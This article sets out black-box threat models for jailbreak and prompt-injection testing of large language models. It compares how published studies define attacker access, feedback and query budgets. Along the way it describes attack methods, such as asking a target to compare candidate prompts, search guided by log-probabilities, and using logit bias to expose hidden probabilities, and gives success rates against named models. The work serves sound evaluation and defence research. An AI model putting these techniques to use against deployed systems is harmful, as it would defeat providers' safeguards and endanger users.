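# Easy and hard black-box settings for testing attacks on large language models

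## What black-box testing means, and what makes a setting easy or hard

Black-box testing of a large language model means attacking it using only its inputs and outputs, without seeing the numbers inside it that produce its answers. Developers, auditors and academic researchers do this to learn how easily someone could make a model behave in ways its developer forbids. They usually report the percentage of attacks that worked. That percentage depends on what the test rules allow the attacker to do as well as on the model, though readers tend to treat it as a fact about the model alone.

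In black-box testing, the tester can't see inside the model. Suppose two people are testing the same chatbot this way. One has an ordinary account, so she can send a message, read the reply, change a few words and try again for as long as she likes. The other can prepare for as long as he wants, but he can send only one message, and the reply to it determines his score. Her job is much easier because she can use each reply to improve her next attempt.

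Both testers appear in published work. The attacker in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) is the account holder, who sends many prompts through a text interface and reads the responses but can't see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (a test built by the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons), Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assume an adversary who submits one prompt and sees one response.

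### The basic terms

A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The broadest distinction is between white-box and black-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, so the attacker can use it to choose which changes to try. A black-box attacker has none of this access and can at most send inputs and see outputs.

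A query is an input the attacker sends to the target while searching for an attack that works. An attempt is a finished attack that gets scored. The account holder may send two hundred queries to prepare one attempt, while the single-message tester makes one attempt without sending any queries first.

Feedback is whatever the target returns for a query. It can be text, a label alone, a notice that a filter blocked the input, or numbers. The most important numbers are log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose a small rewording raises the chance that a reply opens with agreement from 1.0% to 1.2%. The text will almost certainly be a refusal both times, but the log-probability rises from −4.61 to −4.42, which shows that the rewording helped.

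Researchers disagree about whether attacks that use logits or log-probabilities count as black-box. Nasr and colleagues count an attacker who sees logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, as a black-box attacker. *SelfGrader* (2026) puts logits under white-box access, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) classifies attacks that use log-probabilities as "grey-box". The US standards institute NIST (2025) also has a gray-box category in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but gives different examples, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. It seems cleanest to treat log-probabilities as a rich kind of black-box feedback, because the interface returns them in answer to a query and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. "Black-box" then includes many different settings, so a report has to say which feedback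 the attacker receives.

The single-message tester's main tool is a surrogate model, which the attacker controls and uses in place of the target while preparing. An attack prepared on a surrogate and then used on the target is a transfer attack. Maple and colleagues did something close to this when they set up their benchmark. They ran each candidate attack in several configurations on about 15 development prompts against three models, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. One of the three, a small Qwen model, was also one of the eight systems under test. They kept it in and warned that its measured weakness might be biased upward. For that system, they had in effect prepared the attacks on the target itself, so the setting was easier than the label "single prompt" suggests.

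### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal, as scored by a stated judge. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, write it as

$$ASR = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big(C(LLM(x)) = 1\big)$$

Here D is the set of harmful requests and |D| is the number of requests in it. LLM(x) is the model's response to x, and C is the judge, which returns 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The bold **1** counts each unsafe response as one. If the judge marks 46 of 200 responses as unsafe, the attack success rate is 46/200, or 23%.

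C. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and counted a response as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so a high success rate does not establish that the responses were correct or of practical use to a criminal. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any response that does not openly refuse, some require a substantive attempt at an answer, and some require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. They give this as one reason why they could not always reproduce published rates.

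The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a rate counts individual responses or goals with at least one success. If ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals produce 1,000 responses, and the judge flags 50 of them, each for a different goal, the attack success rate is 5% by responses and 50% by goals.

### The two attacks

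In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get output the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. The attacker usually starts with a request the model would refuse and rewrites it until the model answers.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the model will read it, such as in an email or a web page, to redirect the model away from what its user wanted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines it as getting the model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. Nasr and colleagues note that the damage tends to fall on particular users, whose private data may leak or whose files may be deleted.

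### Easy and hard for the attacker

A setting is easy for the attacker if it grants relatively large amounts of knowledge, feedback or query access, and hard if it grants little. In the hardest settings, the attacker has no contact with the target before the final input. The terms can be confusing because fewer attacks succeed in a hard setting, which makes the model's score look better.

The field has no agreed definition of an "easy" or "hard" black-box setting. NIST's black-box category covers attackers with "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge" of the system, with or without query access, so it includes both testers from the opening. Not all settings can be ranked on one scale, either. If one attacker sees log-probabilities but has only 20 queries, and another sees only text but has 5,000, neither setting is plainly harder. One setting is clearly harder than another only when the attacker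 in the easier setting has everything the other attacker has and something more.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls the single-prompt, black-box case a "restrictive setting" and points out that techniques that work there still apply in less restrictive ones. This is right when the easier setting gives the attacker everything the harder one does, because the attacker can ignore any extra access. A failure in a hard setting is much weaker evidence about easier ones, because an attacker who fails when limited to one message might succeed on the thirtieth try if allowed more.

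### "Hard black-box" in the strict sense

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the clearest definition of a hard setting. It sorts attacks on language models by what the attacker needs from the target. White-box attacks need information about the target's internal structure. Black-box attacks don't need that information, but they do need the target's output, either scores or predicted labels. Hard black-box attacks need neither internal information nor output. The attacker also has no access to the target's training data and gets one attempt with a single adversarial sentence.

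They give two practical reasons for studying this case. A deployed model usually sits inside a larger system, and outsiders may see what the system does without seeing what the model returned. A long run of queries also looks suspicious, which makes the attack easier to detect. The idea is older than the name. *SemAttack* (2022) has a "zero-query" setting, in which the attacker writes adversarial texts against BERT, an openly available language model, and then uses them on targets the attacker could not access while preparing the texts.

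Na and colleagues, however, study text classifiers rather than chatbots. Their targets sort text into classes such as spam or toxic, and an attack succeeds when a reworded input changes a correct label to a wrong one. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot wants its output and will read the reply, so the definition has to be adapted. The natural reading is that the attacker gets nothing from the target before sending the final input.

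"No information about the target" is also slightly overstated. The attacker in *Q-FAKER* knows the classifier's task, because the surrogate has to learn the same task from different data. Banning access to the target also doesn't limit how much an attacker can prepare. Na and colleagues' surrogate is the old language model GPT-2 with one small added layer of about 1,000 trainable parameters, while CT-GAT, an earlier attack that they place in the same hard category, trained on 1.5 million adversarial examples. And access helps only if the attack can use it. In their experiment, the query-free method outscored rivals that could see the target's output but had at most ten queries.

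### Looser labels

Other papers use terms that sound about as severe for milder settings. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "strict" black-box setting in which the attacker observes only input-output behaviour. The attacker may still query the target repeatedly, though with an incentive to limit the number of queries, and may study the internals of a separate open model for hints. The word "strict" adds little here, because *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives much the same powers to an attacker it calls simply "black-box".

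"Text-only" is a more informative term because it describes the feedback the attacker gets. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses it for interfaces that return text without scores, such as Anthropic's Claude interface, and calls this the most challenging scenario. It is harder than attacking an interface that exposes probabilities, but the attacker can still send repeated queries, and needed between 5 and 450 on average, depending on the task. This attacker is again the account holder, and Na and colleagues would class her attack as an ordinary black-box attack.

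"Realistic" is the least useful of these words. Zhang and colleagues apply it to their text-only attacker with repeated queries. Xu, Ying and colleagues apply it to an attacker who submits each constructed request to the target once and may use other models to help write it. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks with hundreds of queries do not reflect real deployments, where providers cap usage and suspend accounts. Each may be right about some attacker, but the word does not specify the attacker's access, so a reader still has to look up what the attacker could see and how often they could query the target.

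### Two confusions about the word "hard"

The "hard" in "hard-label" describes the label the target returns, whereas the "hard" in "hard black-box" describes the difficulty of the setting. A spam filter that answers "spam, 83%" returns a soft label, and one that answers only "spam" returns a hard label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) attacks classifiers that reveal only the top predicted class. Its method queries the target repeatedly, over as many as 100 rounds of search, and uses the class returned each time. Such attacks, which NIST calls decision-based, are harder than attacks that use scores but much easier than making a single attempt with no queries.

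| Label | Used by | What the attacker sees before the final input | Repeated queries | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard black-box | Na and colleagues | Nothing | No | Yes, a surrogate |
| Hard-label | Maheshwary and colleagues | The predicted class | Yes | No |
| Text-only | Zhang and colleagues | Generated text | Yes | No |
| Strict | Chen and colleagues | Final responses | Yes, as few as possible | Yes, an open model |
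| Realistic | Xu, Ying and colleagues | Nothing in reply to that request | No, one submission per request | Yes |
| Realistic | *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* | Generated text | Yes | Not specified |

A hard setting can also be confused with a hard set of test questions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the two by defining a threat model for jailbreaking formally, with three components: the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests that the test draws from, and the conditions, meaning the constraints, resources and information that govern the attack. Easy and hard settings differ in the conditions. Using requests that models refuse more firmly changes the distribution but not the attacker's access.

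Choosing the requests for a test can take a lot of work. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 prompts and ran them on 12 systems. Within each category of harm, they kept the prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two systems, ranked those by how many systems had responded safely, and took the top 75. Two human reviewers then picked 24 per category, which made 264 prompts over 11 categories. This favours requests that most models already handle well, so an attack has some safe behaviour to break. Different prompts would probably have changed the success rates, but the adversary would still have had one prompt and one response.

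Suppose one team reports an attack success rate of 60% on a model and another reports 20%. The second team may have used a harder setting, in which the attacker couldn't query the model repeatedly. Or both attackers may have had the same query access, and the second team tested requests that the model refuses more firmly, which doesn't make the setting harder.

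## Recording what the attacker can see and do

To tell which explanation is right, a reader needs to know what each team's attacker could see and do. "Black-box" means only that the attacker had no access to weights, gradients or internal states. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds limits on queries, computing resources and time, and notes that these assumptions directly affect the measured outcome. This is a reasonable start, but researchers who attack image classifiers already had a fuller list.

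### A classification built on image attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, collected 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023 and sorted them by what they assume about the attacker. An image classifier names what is in a picture, and the attacker changes the pixels slightly to make it name something else. The classification has four axes, each with levels running from less knowledge to more.

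Query access is either interactive or absent. A malware author trying to get past a victim's scanner has no query access if they can't send anything to that scanner beforehand. An attacker who owns the machine running the model can query it without limit, but still has only black-box access if a protected area of the chip keeps the parameters encrypted. Most interactive attackers can send only a limited number of queries, because of rate limits, the price of queries or the wish not to look suspicious.

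The classifier's feedback may be only a label ("tabby cat"), the scores of the k most likely classes, or the scores of all classes. Even with k = 1, the attacker learns more from the score than from a label alone.

The remaining two axes describe data the attacker already has. Quality means whether this data overlaps with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all. The overlap is between kinds of data, so the attacker doesn't need the same pictures. Quantity means whether there is enough data to train a model useful for the attack. Suya and colleagues set no fixed threshold for "enough", but suggest that a tester could check whether a surrogate trained on the data comes within a chosen margin of the target's accuracy.

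Pretrained models get a sub-axis because an attacker who downloads a public model in effect benefits from the data it was trained on. Suya and colleagues record such an attacker as having no data of their own, and set the quality level according to the data used to train the downloaded model.

Query access and feedback together give four columns, and the data axes give six rows. Half of the 24 cells are empty, meaning that Suya and colleagues knew of no attack that assumed that combination. Eight of the 12 empty cells belong to attackers with plenty of data that matches the target's only partly or not at all. Yet they think that case is perhaps the most relevant in practice, because anyone can gather roughly similar pictures from the internet, while few people can sample from a company's private training data.

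### What carries over to language models

Query access carries over unchanged. Feedback needs new levels, such as only a filter's notice that the input was blocked, generated text, log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, and scores for every token. Generated text can carry much more information than a label, and the attacker can ask the target model questions. Zhang and colleagues' text-only attack asks the model which of two candidate inputs comes closer to the goal.

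Recording the exact feedback also avoids the dispute over whether attacks that use log-probabilities count as black-box. *TASO* (2025) classifies them as black-box and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) as gray-box, but readers who use either label can understand a specification such as "log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens".

The data axes still apply to some attacks on text. Na and colleagues used a surrogate trained on one collection of emails to attack a spam filter trained on another, with the same labels but different emails. They had about 200,000 training examples across their tasks, so they had plenty of partly matching data but no queries. Suya and colleagues found no image attack for that combination.

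People who jailbreak chatbots seldom train a surrogate from scratch, and the developers of closed models keep their training data secret. Which other models the attacker may use matters more, so the sub-axis for pretrained models has to become a main entry. It should also record whether the attacker uses each model as a surrogate, as a writer that drafts and rewrites prompts, or as a judge that rates the target's replies.

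Two attackers can both be "text-only" even though one has much more help, so the auxiliary models an attacker may use need their own line in the record. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), the attacker sees generated text but no token probabilities, has a budget of B queries, and may use one auxiliary model to write prompts and an external evaluator to assess the replies. Zhang and colleagues' attacker also sees only text and has a query budget, but their threat model rules out surrogate and auxiliary models.

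### What a language-model specification has to add

Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot has a system prompt, holds a conversation and can give different answers to the same input. The specification has to cover all three.

Researchers should record whether the attacker can read the system prompt and whether the attacker can write it. A person using a company's chatbot can usually do neither. A developer who pays for direct access to the model normally writes the system prompt, and could use it to make the model more permissive before the attack starts.

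The next entry is how much control the attacker has over the reply. A language model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Some interfaces let the user set the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Some also allow pre-filling, where the user writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Xu, Hu and colleagues exclude pre-filling because they want to study jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour. That suits their purpose, but a developer whose product offers pre-filling would need to test it.

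The specification should give both the number of queries and the length of each conversation, which are easy to confuse. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) restricts its threat model to single-turn attacks, in which each conversation consists of one message and one reply, but its attacker can still try one rewording after another in new conversations. A limit of 200 queries could mean 200 such conversations, or ten conversations of 20 turns each, in which the attacker can build up to the request gradually.

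The specification should say what kind of defence is in place, whether the attacker knows about it, and what it returns. *The Art of the Jailbreak*, for example, describes a safety-trained model with lightweight classifiers such as LlamaGuard or PromptGuard. In one of Nasr and colleagues' attacks, the attacker receives the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, whereas many products would show only a stock refusal. The model's own feedback would be the same in both cases, so a form with a single line for feedback would not record the difference.

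Finally, the specification should at least state whether the test includes account bans and how many accounts the attacker may open. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* separates an ordinary prompt user from an "adaptive query adversary", who sends many queries and learns from the replies, and lists query throttling and anomaly detection among the defences against the latter. Zhang and colleagues also point out that providers could look for long runs of similar queries. If a provider does this, the nominal query budget overstates how many queries the attacker can send. For example, if each query had an independent 2% chance of getting the account closed, the chance of sending all 200 queries would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, although real bans are not independent events.

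A specification for the account holder in the opening example could read as follows. She may send 200 queries in a week from one account, in conversations of up to ten turns. She sees the generated text and any notice that a filter has blocked her message, but no probabilities. She can't read or change the system prompt, set the temperature or write the start of the reply. She may use one open model to draft messages and another to judge the replies. She knows the product has a filter but not which one. The provider closes her account after three flagged messages.

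### Three levels of access

Nasr and colleagues use a much shorter scheme for testing defences, with white-box access and two black-box levels. At one black-box level, the attacker sees the model's scores (logits) for all possible tokens. At the other, called generation-only, the attacker sees only the final output.

The two black-box levels are the ends of Suya and colleagues' feedback axis, and an interface that returns log-probabilities for 20 tokens falls between them. Both levels also apply only to attackers who can query the target, so neither covers Na and colleagues' attacker or the single-message tester.

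The scheme also deliberately leaves out limits on computing power. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how many resources it takes to break it. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours lacks the kind of security that cryptography offers. The assumption suits their question, but a successful attack under these rules doesn't establish that a poorly funded attacker could do the same.

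The three levels nest, because someone with the weights can run the model and compute the scores, and someone with the scores can sample text from them. If the rest of the specification is the same, each level therefore permits every attack possible at the level below it.

### When two settings can be ranked

This kind of nesting is what makes it possible to say that one setting is easier than another. Call the settings E and H. Keep the target, the harmful requests and the judge the same, and let an "attack" mean a complete plan, including what to do after each possible reply. Write A_E and A_H for the sets of attacks that the two settings permit, and s(a) for the true success rate of attack a. If E permits every attack that H permits, then

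$$a \in A_H \;\Rightarrow\; a \in A_E \;\Rightarrow\; s(a) \le \max_{b \in A_E} s(b)$$

$$\text{and so}\quad \max_{a \in A_H} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in A_E} s(b)$$

The first line holds for every attack in H, including the best one. The second line follows, so the best possible success rate in E is at least as high as in H.

The argument applies only if both attackers face the same target. Suppose E is a company's developer interface, which reveals log-probabilities, and H is the company's chat app, which doesn't. If the app also runs a filter that the developer interface lacks, the attackers face different systems and the derivation doesn't apply. The extra access must also be optional. An attacker with a larger query budget can stop early, but if the test forces an attacker to send 50 warm-up messages to a monitored account, that attacker may be worse off than one who sends a single message.

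In many pairs of settings, each attacker can do something the other can't. In the earlier example, one attacker sees log-probabilities but has only 20 queries, while the other sees only text but has 5,000. The first can use attacks that read log-probabilities, and the second can use attacks that need more than 20 queries. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so the tester can't derive which setting is easier. One may well be easier against a particular model, but the tester would have to find that out by experiment.

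The 24 cells in Suya and colleagues' grid form 276 pairs of attackers. If we accept their ordering of the levels, one attacker is at least as well off on every axis, and better off on at least one, in 156 of those pairs. In the other 120 pairs (43%), each attacker has an advantage the other lacks.

Language models make the problem worse because the form needs more entries for them. It could also ask whether the attacker can read the system prompt, hold long conversations, set the temperature, know the defence and keep the account after a flagged message. These five yes-or-no questions bring the number of possible settings to 768, and about 85% of the pairs of settings have no ranking. Researchers use only a few of those settings, so the share among real tests could be quite different. Still, a claim that one black-box test was "harder" than another needs to be checked against each entry on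 the form.

### Why measured rates can come out in the wrong order

The derivation is about the best possible attack, which nobody can observe. A test runs one or a few attacks, and none of them can have a true success rate higher than the best attack's. Apart from sampling noise and judge errors, a measured rate is therefore a lower bound on the highest success rate possible in the setting.

Suppose the best possible success rates are 80% in setting E and 50% in setting H. One team gets 30% with a mediocre attack in E, and another gets 45% with a very good attack in H. The published numbers then make H look easier. This happens in practice. When Suya and colleagues adapted an attack to use the top class's score, it mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label.

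An attack's measured success rate can be far below the best rate possible with the same access. Suya and colleagues ran one transfer attack on an image classifier for longer than usual, and its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. The extra computation ran entirely on the attacker's own surrogate models, so the attacker learned nothing new about the target.

A 45% success rate in H therefore guarantees that the best rate in E is at least 45%, but a low rate doesn't show that the best rate in either setting is low. As Nasr and colleagues write, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

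### Four published setups on one form

The table below shows the form filled in for four published setups. The entry for Zhang and colleagues covers their jailbreak experiment. The entry for Nasr and colleagues covers only their search attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising candidates. They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an AI agent carries out office tasks and the attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads.

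| | Na and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Text classifiers | Eight open-weight chat models | Llama, GPT and Claude models | AI agents, with and without added defences |
| Queries before the final input | None | None, apart from one model also used in preparation | Up to 200 | Up to 800 |
| Feedback from the model | None | None that the attacker can act on | Generated text | Text and the results of tool calls |
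| Attacker's own data | A different dataset for the same task, enough to train on | About 15 development prompts | Starting templates tailored to each model | Earlier attempts and their scores |
| Other models | GPT-2 as surrogate | Three models for choosing attack configurations | None during the search | One to write candidates, one to rate them |
| System prompt | Does not apply | Hidden | Not specified | Not specified |
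| Defence | None in the main test | Whatever the system includes, hidden from the attacker | The model's own safety training | Varies; detectors return a score and a decision |
| Conversation | One text | One message, no history | Separate prompts | One planted text per agent run |
| Control over sampling | None | None, fixed settings | Not specified | Not specified |
| Bans and rate limits | Do not arise | Not included | Not included | Not included |

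Zhang and colleagues' attacker uses no other models, but in the main jailbreak experiment it starts from templates that earlier researchers had customised for each target. Those researchers had therefore studied the targets before the attacker made the first of its 200 queries. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that starts from random text, which fits the stated threat model better.

Each of Nasr and colleagues' other three attacks would need its own column. Their gradient attack is white-box, and they used it against only one defence. Their human contestants did not know whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which is more than a generation-only attacker sees.

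The reinforcement-learning attack is the hardest to grade, and a reader could not tell from the label "black-box" what access it uses. It trains an attacker model over 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case, and gives that model the method section of the paper that proposed the defence. Nasr and colleagues describe this family of attacks as well suited to settings where only outputs are available, but their scoring uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Computing perplexity requires token probabilities, so the attack belongs at the logits level of their scale. Against one defence, which depends on a secret key, the score also includes the probability a second model assigns to the key.

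The form also helps readers check rankings that seem obvious. Zhang and colleagues' setting looks easier than Maple and colleagues', but the two can't be strictly ranked because each attacker can do something the other can't. Zhang and colleagues' attacker has 200 queries and reads every reply, but the rules forbid the use of other models. Maple and colleagues' attacker has only one message, but they chose their attack configurations by trying them on other models. Even if Zhang and colleagues' attacker could use other models, readers would still need to check the form's line on sampling. Maple and colleagues fixed the generation settings, and the ranking holds only if the attacker with 200 queries could have used the same ones.

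## Choosing what each query returns

An attacker who can query the target usually searches by trial and error. They make a small change to the input, check whether it helped, and keep it if it did. Checking is the difficult part, and the number of queries it takes depends mostly on what each query returns.

In the earlier example, a rewording raises the chance of agreement from 1.0% to 1.2%. An attacker who sees log-probabilities can read this improvement directly, as a rise of about 0.2. The readings vary a little. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard deviation of 0.068 when one prompt was scored 1,000 times through OpenAI's interface. With noise of that size, two or three queries per wording would be enough to detect the improvement.

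An attacker who sees only text has to count agreeing replies. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting this difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.010 \times 0.990 + 0.012 \times 0.988]}{(0.012-0.010)^2} \approx 43{,}000$$

replies to each wording. If the interface always returns the most likely text, counting doesn't work at all, because both wordings get the same refusal every time. A notice that a filter blocked the input usually hides even more, since the attacker never learns how the model would have answered.

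### Getting a signal out of text

Zhang and colleagues avoid the counting by asking the target which of two candidate inputs is closer to the goal. They first tried a confidence rating from 1 to 100. To check the answers, they used an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose true scores they could read. The ratings were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to show a small improvement.

Comparisons worked better, and on average they agreed with the true scores. The model picked the worse candidate only when the two had close true scores. More often it rejected an improvement, which wastes queries but doesn't send the search in the wrong direction.

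They then compared three conditions: the starting attack before any search, a search guided by log-probabilities, and a search guided by text alone.

For prompt injection, they adapted AgentDojo into 56 test cases, covering four kinds of user task and 14 kinds of injected instruction. An attack succeeds if the model carries out the injected instruction, for example by calling the function that sends an email, so nobody has to judge the wording of a reply. They don't state a query budget for this task.

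The jailbreak experiments used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and allowed 200 queries per request. Two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, judged the responses, and a response counted as a success if a judge found harmful content in it.

| Task | Target | Before the search | With log-probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
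| Prompt injection | GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Prompt injection | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Prompt injection | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not exposed | 55.4% |
| Prompt injection | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not exposed | 62.5% |
| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak | GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
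| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not exposed | 100% |
| Jailbreak | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not exposed | 40% |

On GPT-4o, the two kinds of feedback did about equally well, with 43 successes (76.8%) against 42 (75.0%). The Llama-3.1-70B row in the prompt-injection test is harder to interpret because the conditions may not have used exactly the same cases. Its first two percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 57, but not out of 56.

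The prompt-injection rows are also weak evidence of which model is safer. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 a defensive system prompt, because the attacks would otherwise have succeeded too easily before the search began. The other models had only their default protections.

The Claude results matter most for choosing a setting because they show that a search can succeed without log-probabilities. The success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 0% to 40%, with an average of 79 queries. With only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to 54%, but it is far from zero.

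Part of the gain on some models may come from extra tries. On GPT-4.1 mini, the starting attack worked 28% of the time, and the text-only search took 4.9 queries on average. Five independent tries at 28% each would succeed at least once about 81% of the time (1 − 0.72⁵). The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others. A control that made the same random changes but ignored the replies would show how much the feedback contributed, but Zhang and colleagues report none. Extra tries are less likely to explain the Claude jailbreaks, where the starting attack had a 0% success rate.

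Starting the search from random text instead of a template prepared for the target lowered the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 100% to 78% and raised the average number of queries from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate stayed at 100%.

### Why text beat log-probabilities on GPT-4.1 mini

On GPT-4.1 mini, the attacker with less information succeeded 49 times out of 50, compared with 28 for the attacker with more information. This difference is too large to be due to chance.

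*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) introduced the log-probability attack, which searches for text that makes the model more likely to open its reply with agreement. Zhang and colleagues think pushing directly for agreement probably triggers the model's defences, whereas a request to compare two prompts looks harmless. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also say they saw the pattern consistently in both tasks, which overstates their results. On GPT-4o the log-probability attack succeeded in one more case, and on three of the four jailbreak targets that exposed log-probabilities, both attacks had a 100% success rate.

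There are other possible explanations. Andriushchenko and colleagues customised their attack for each model they tested, but not for GPT-4.1 mini, which came out in 2025, after their paper. They also allowed up to 10,000 search steps, with up to ten restarts. If the rerun had the same 200-query budget as the text-only attack, it could take at most a fiftieth as many steps as one full run of the original.

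An attacker who receives log-probabilities can ignore them and run the comparison attack, so the result doesn't show that less information helps attackers, whichever explanation is right.

### The same search on images

Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on models that accept images. They started from an existing attack that uses scores and replaced its rule for keeping a change. Each attack had 1,000 queries to alter a picture slightly until the model answered that the object shown was absent. They used 57 pictures that all the models had recognised correctly. In some runs, the search started from a picture already altered to fool surrogate models.

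| Model | Text only | Log-probabilities | Text only, surrogate start | Log-probabilities, surrogate start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% | 66.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% | 77.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% | 71.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% | 70.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

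The value of feedback depends on what else the attacker has. Without surrogates, attacks worked better with log-probabilities on five of the six models, often by a wide margin. The larger Llama model is an unexplained exception. Starting from an attack developed on surrogates narrowed most of the gaps. On GPT-4o mini, the advantage of log-probabilities shrank from 37 percentage points to 3.5, because the attacker had developed most of the attack before sending a query.

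The three Qwen models show how text-only testing can mislead. In text-only tests, the smallest looks the most robust, at 5.3%, and the largest the least, at 47.4%. But with log-probabilities, the smallest is one of the easiest targets, at 93.0%. It seemed robust because it couldn't do the comparison task. It always chose the first picture, even when Zhang and colleagues swapped the order, so the attacker learned nothing from its answers.

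Refusals can also remove the signal. GPT-4o mini refused to compare prompts during jailbreak attempts, and the jailbreak results contain no row for it. Both models returned text, but it was useless to this attack. A tester who gets a low text-only success rate should read the replies before attributing it to the model's defences. If the target refused every comparison, the search had almost no feedback to guide it, and an attacker who used another model to judge the replies might do better.

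Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such comparisons. This training would probably weaken their attack, but testing a model against only that attack would overstate the improvement.

### An older case from image classifiers

An experiment by Suya and colleagues is an earlier example of the same pattern. Each attack had up to 100,000 queries to make an image classifier give a particular wrong label. One attack saw only the predicted label, while two others also saw the top class's score. One of these two was the best published attack for that setting, and the other was the team's adaptation of a strong attack that normally sees all the scores. The adaptation clearly beat the published attack and reached a success rate of over 30%, but it still trailed the label-only attack for most of the test.

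The top score is awkward to use because it gives the attacker no information about their chosen class until that class ranks first. Suya and colleagues also knew of only one earlier attack designed for this setting. They conclude that there is much room for better attacks, and they think attackers should be able to use the extra score.

At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the scores succeeded nearly every time. The extra information therefore helped a great deal once researchers had worked out how to use it.

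Suya and colleagues recommend also running baseline attacks that use only part of the available information. If a language model returns log-probabilities, the tester should run text-only attacks too and report the best result.

### How interface options changed the setting

A provider can make a setting easier or harder without changing the model. The clearest example comes from the history of two options in OpenAI's API. One returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let users add a number to any token's logit, for example to stop the model from using a word.

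Together, the two options revealed much more than five log-probabilities. A user could add a large bias to an unlikely token, which lifted it into the top five, and then subtract the bias. Let R be the token that was originally most likely, and let B be the bias added to token i. If z stands for the original logits and y for the reported log-probabilities, then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Suppose B is 20 and the interface reports −0.05 for token i and −3.10 for R. The original difference is −0.05 + 3.10 − 20, or −16.95, so token i was about 23 million times less likely than R. Without B, token i would never have appeared in the list of five.

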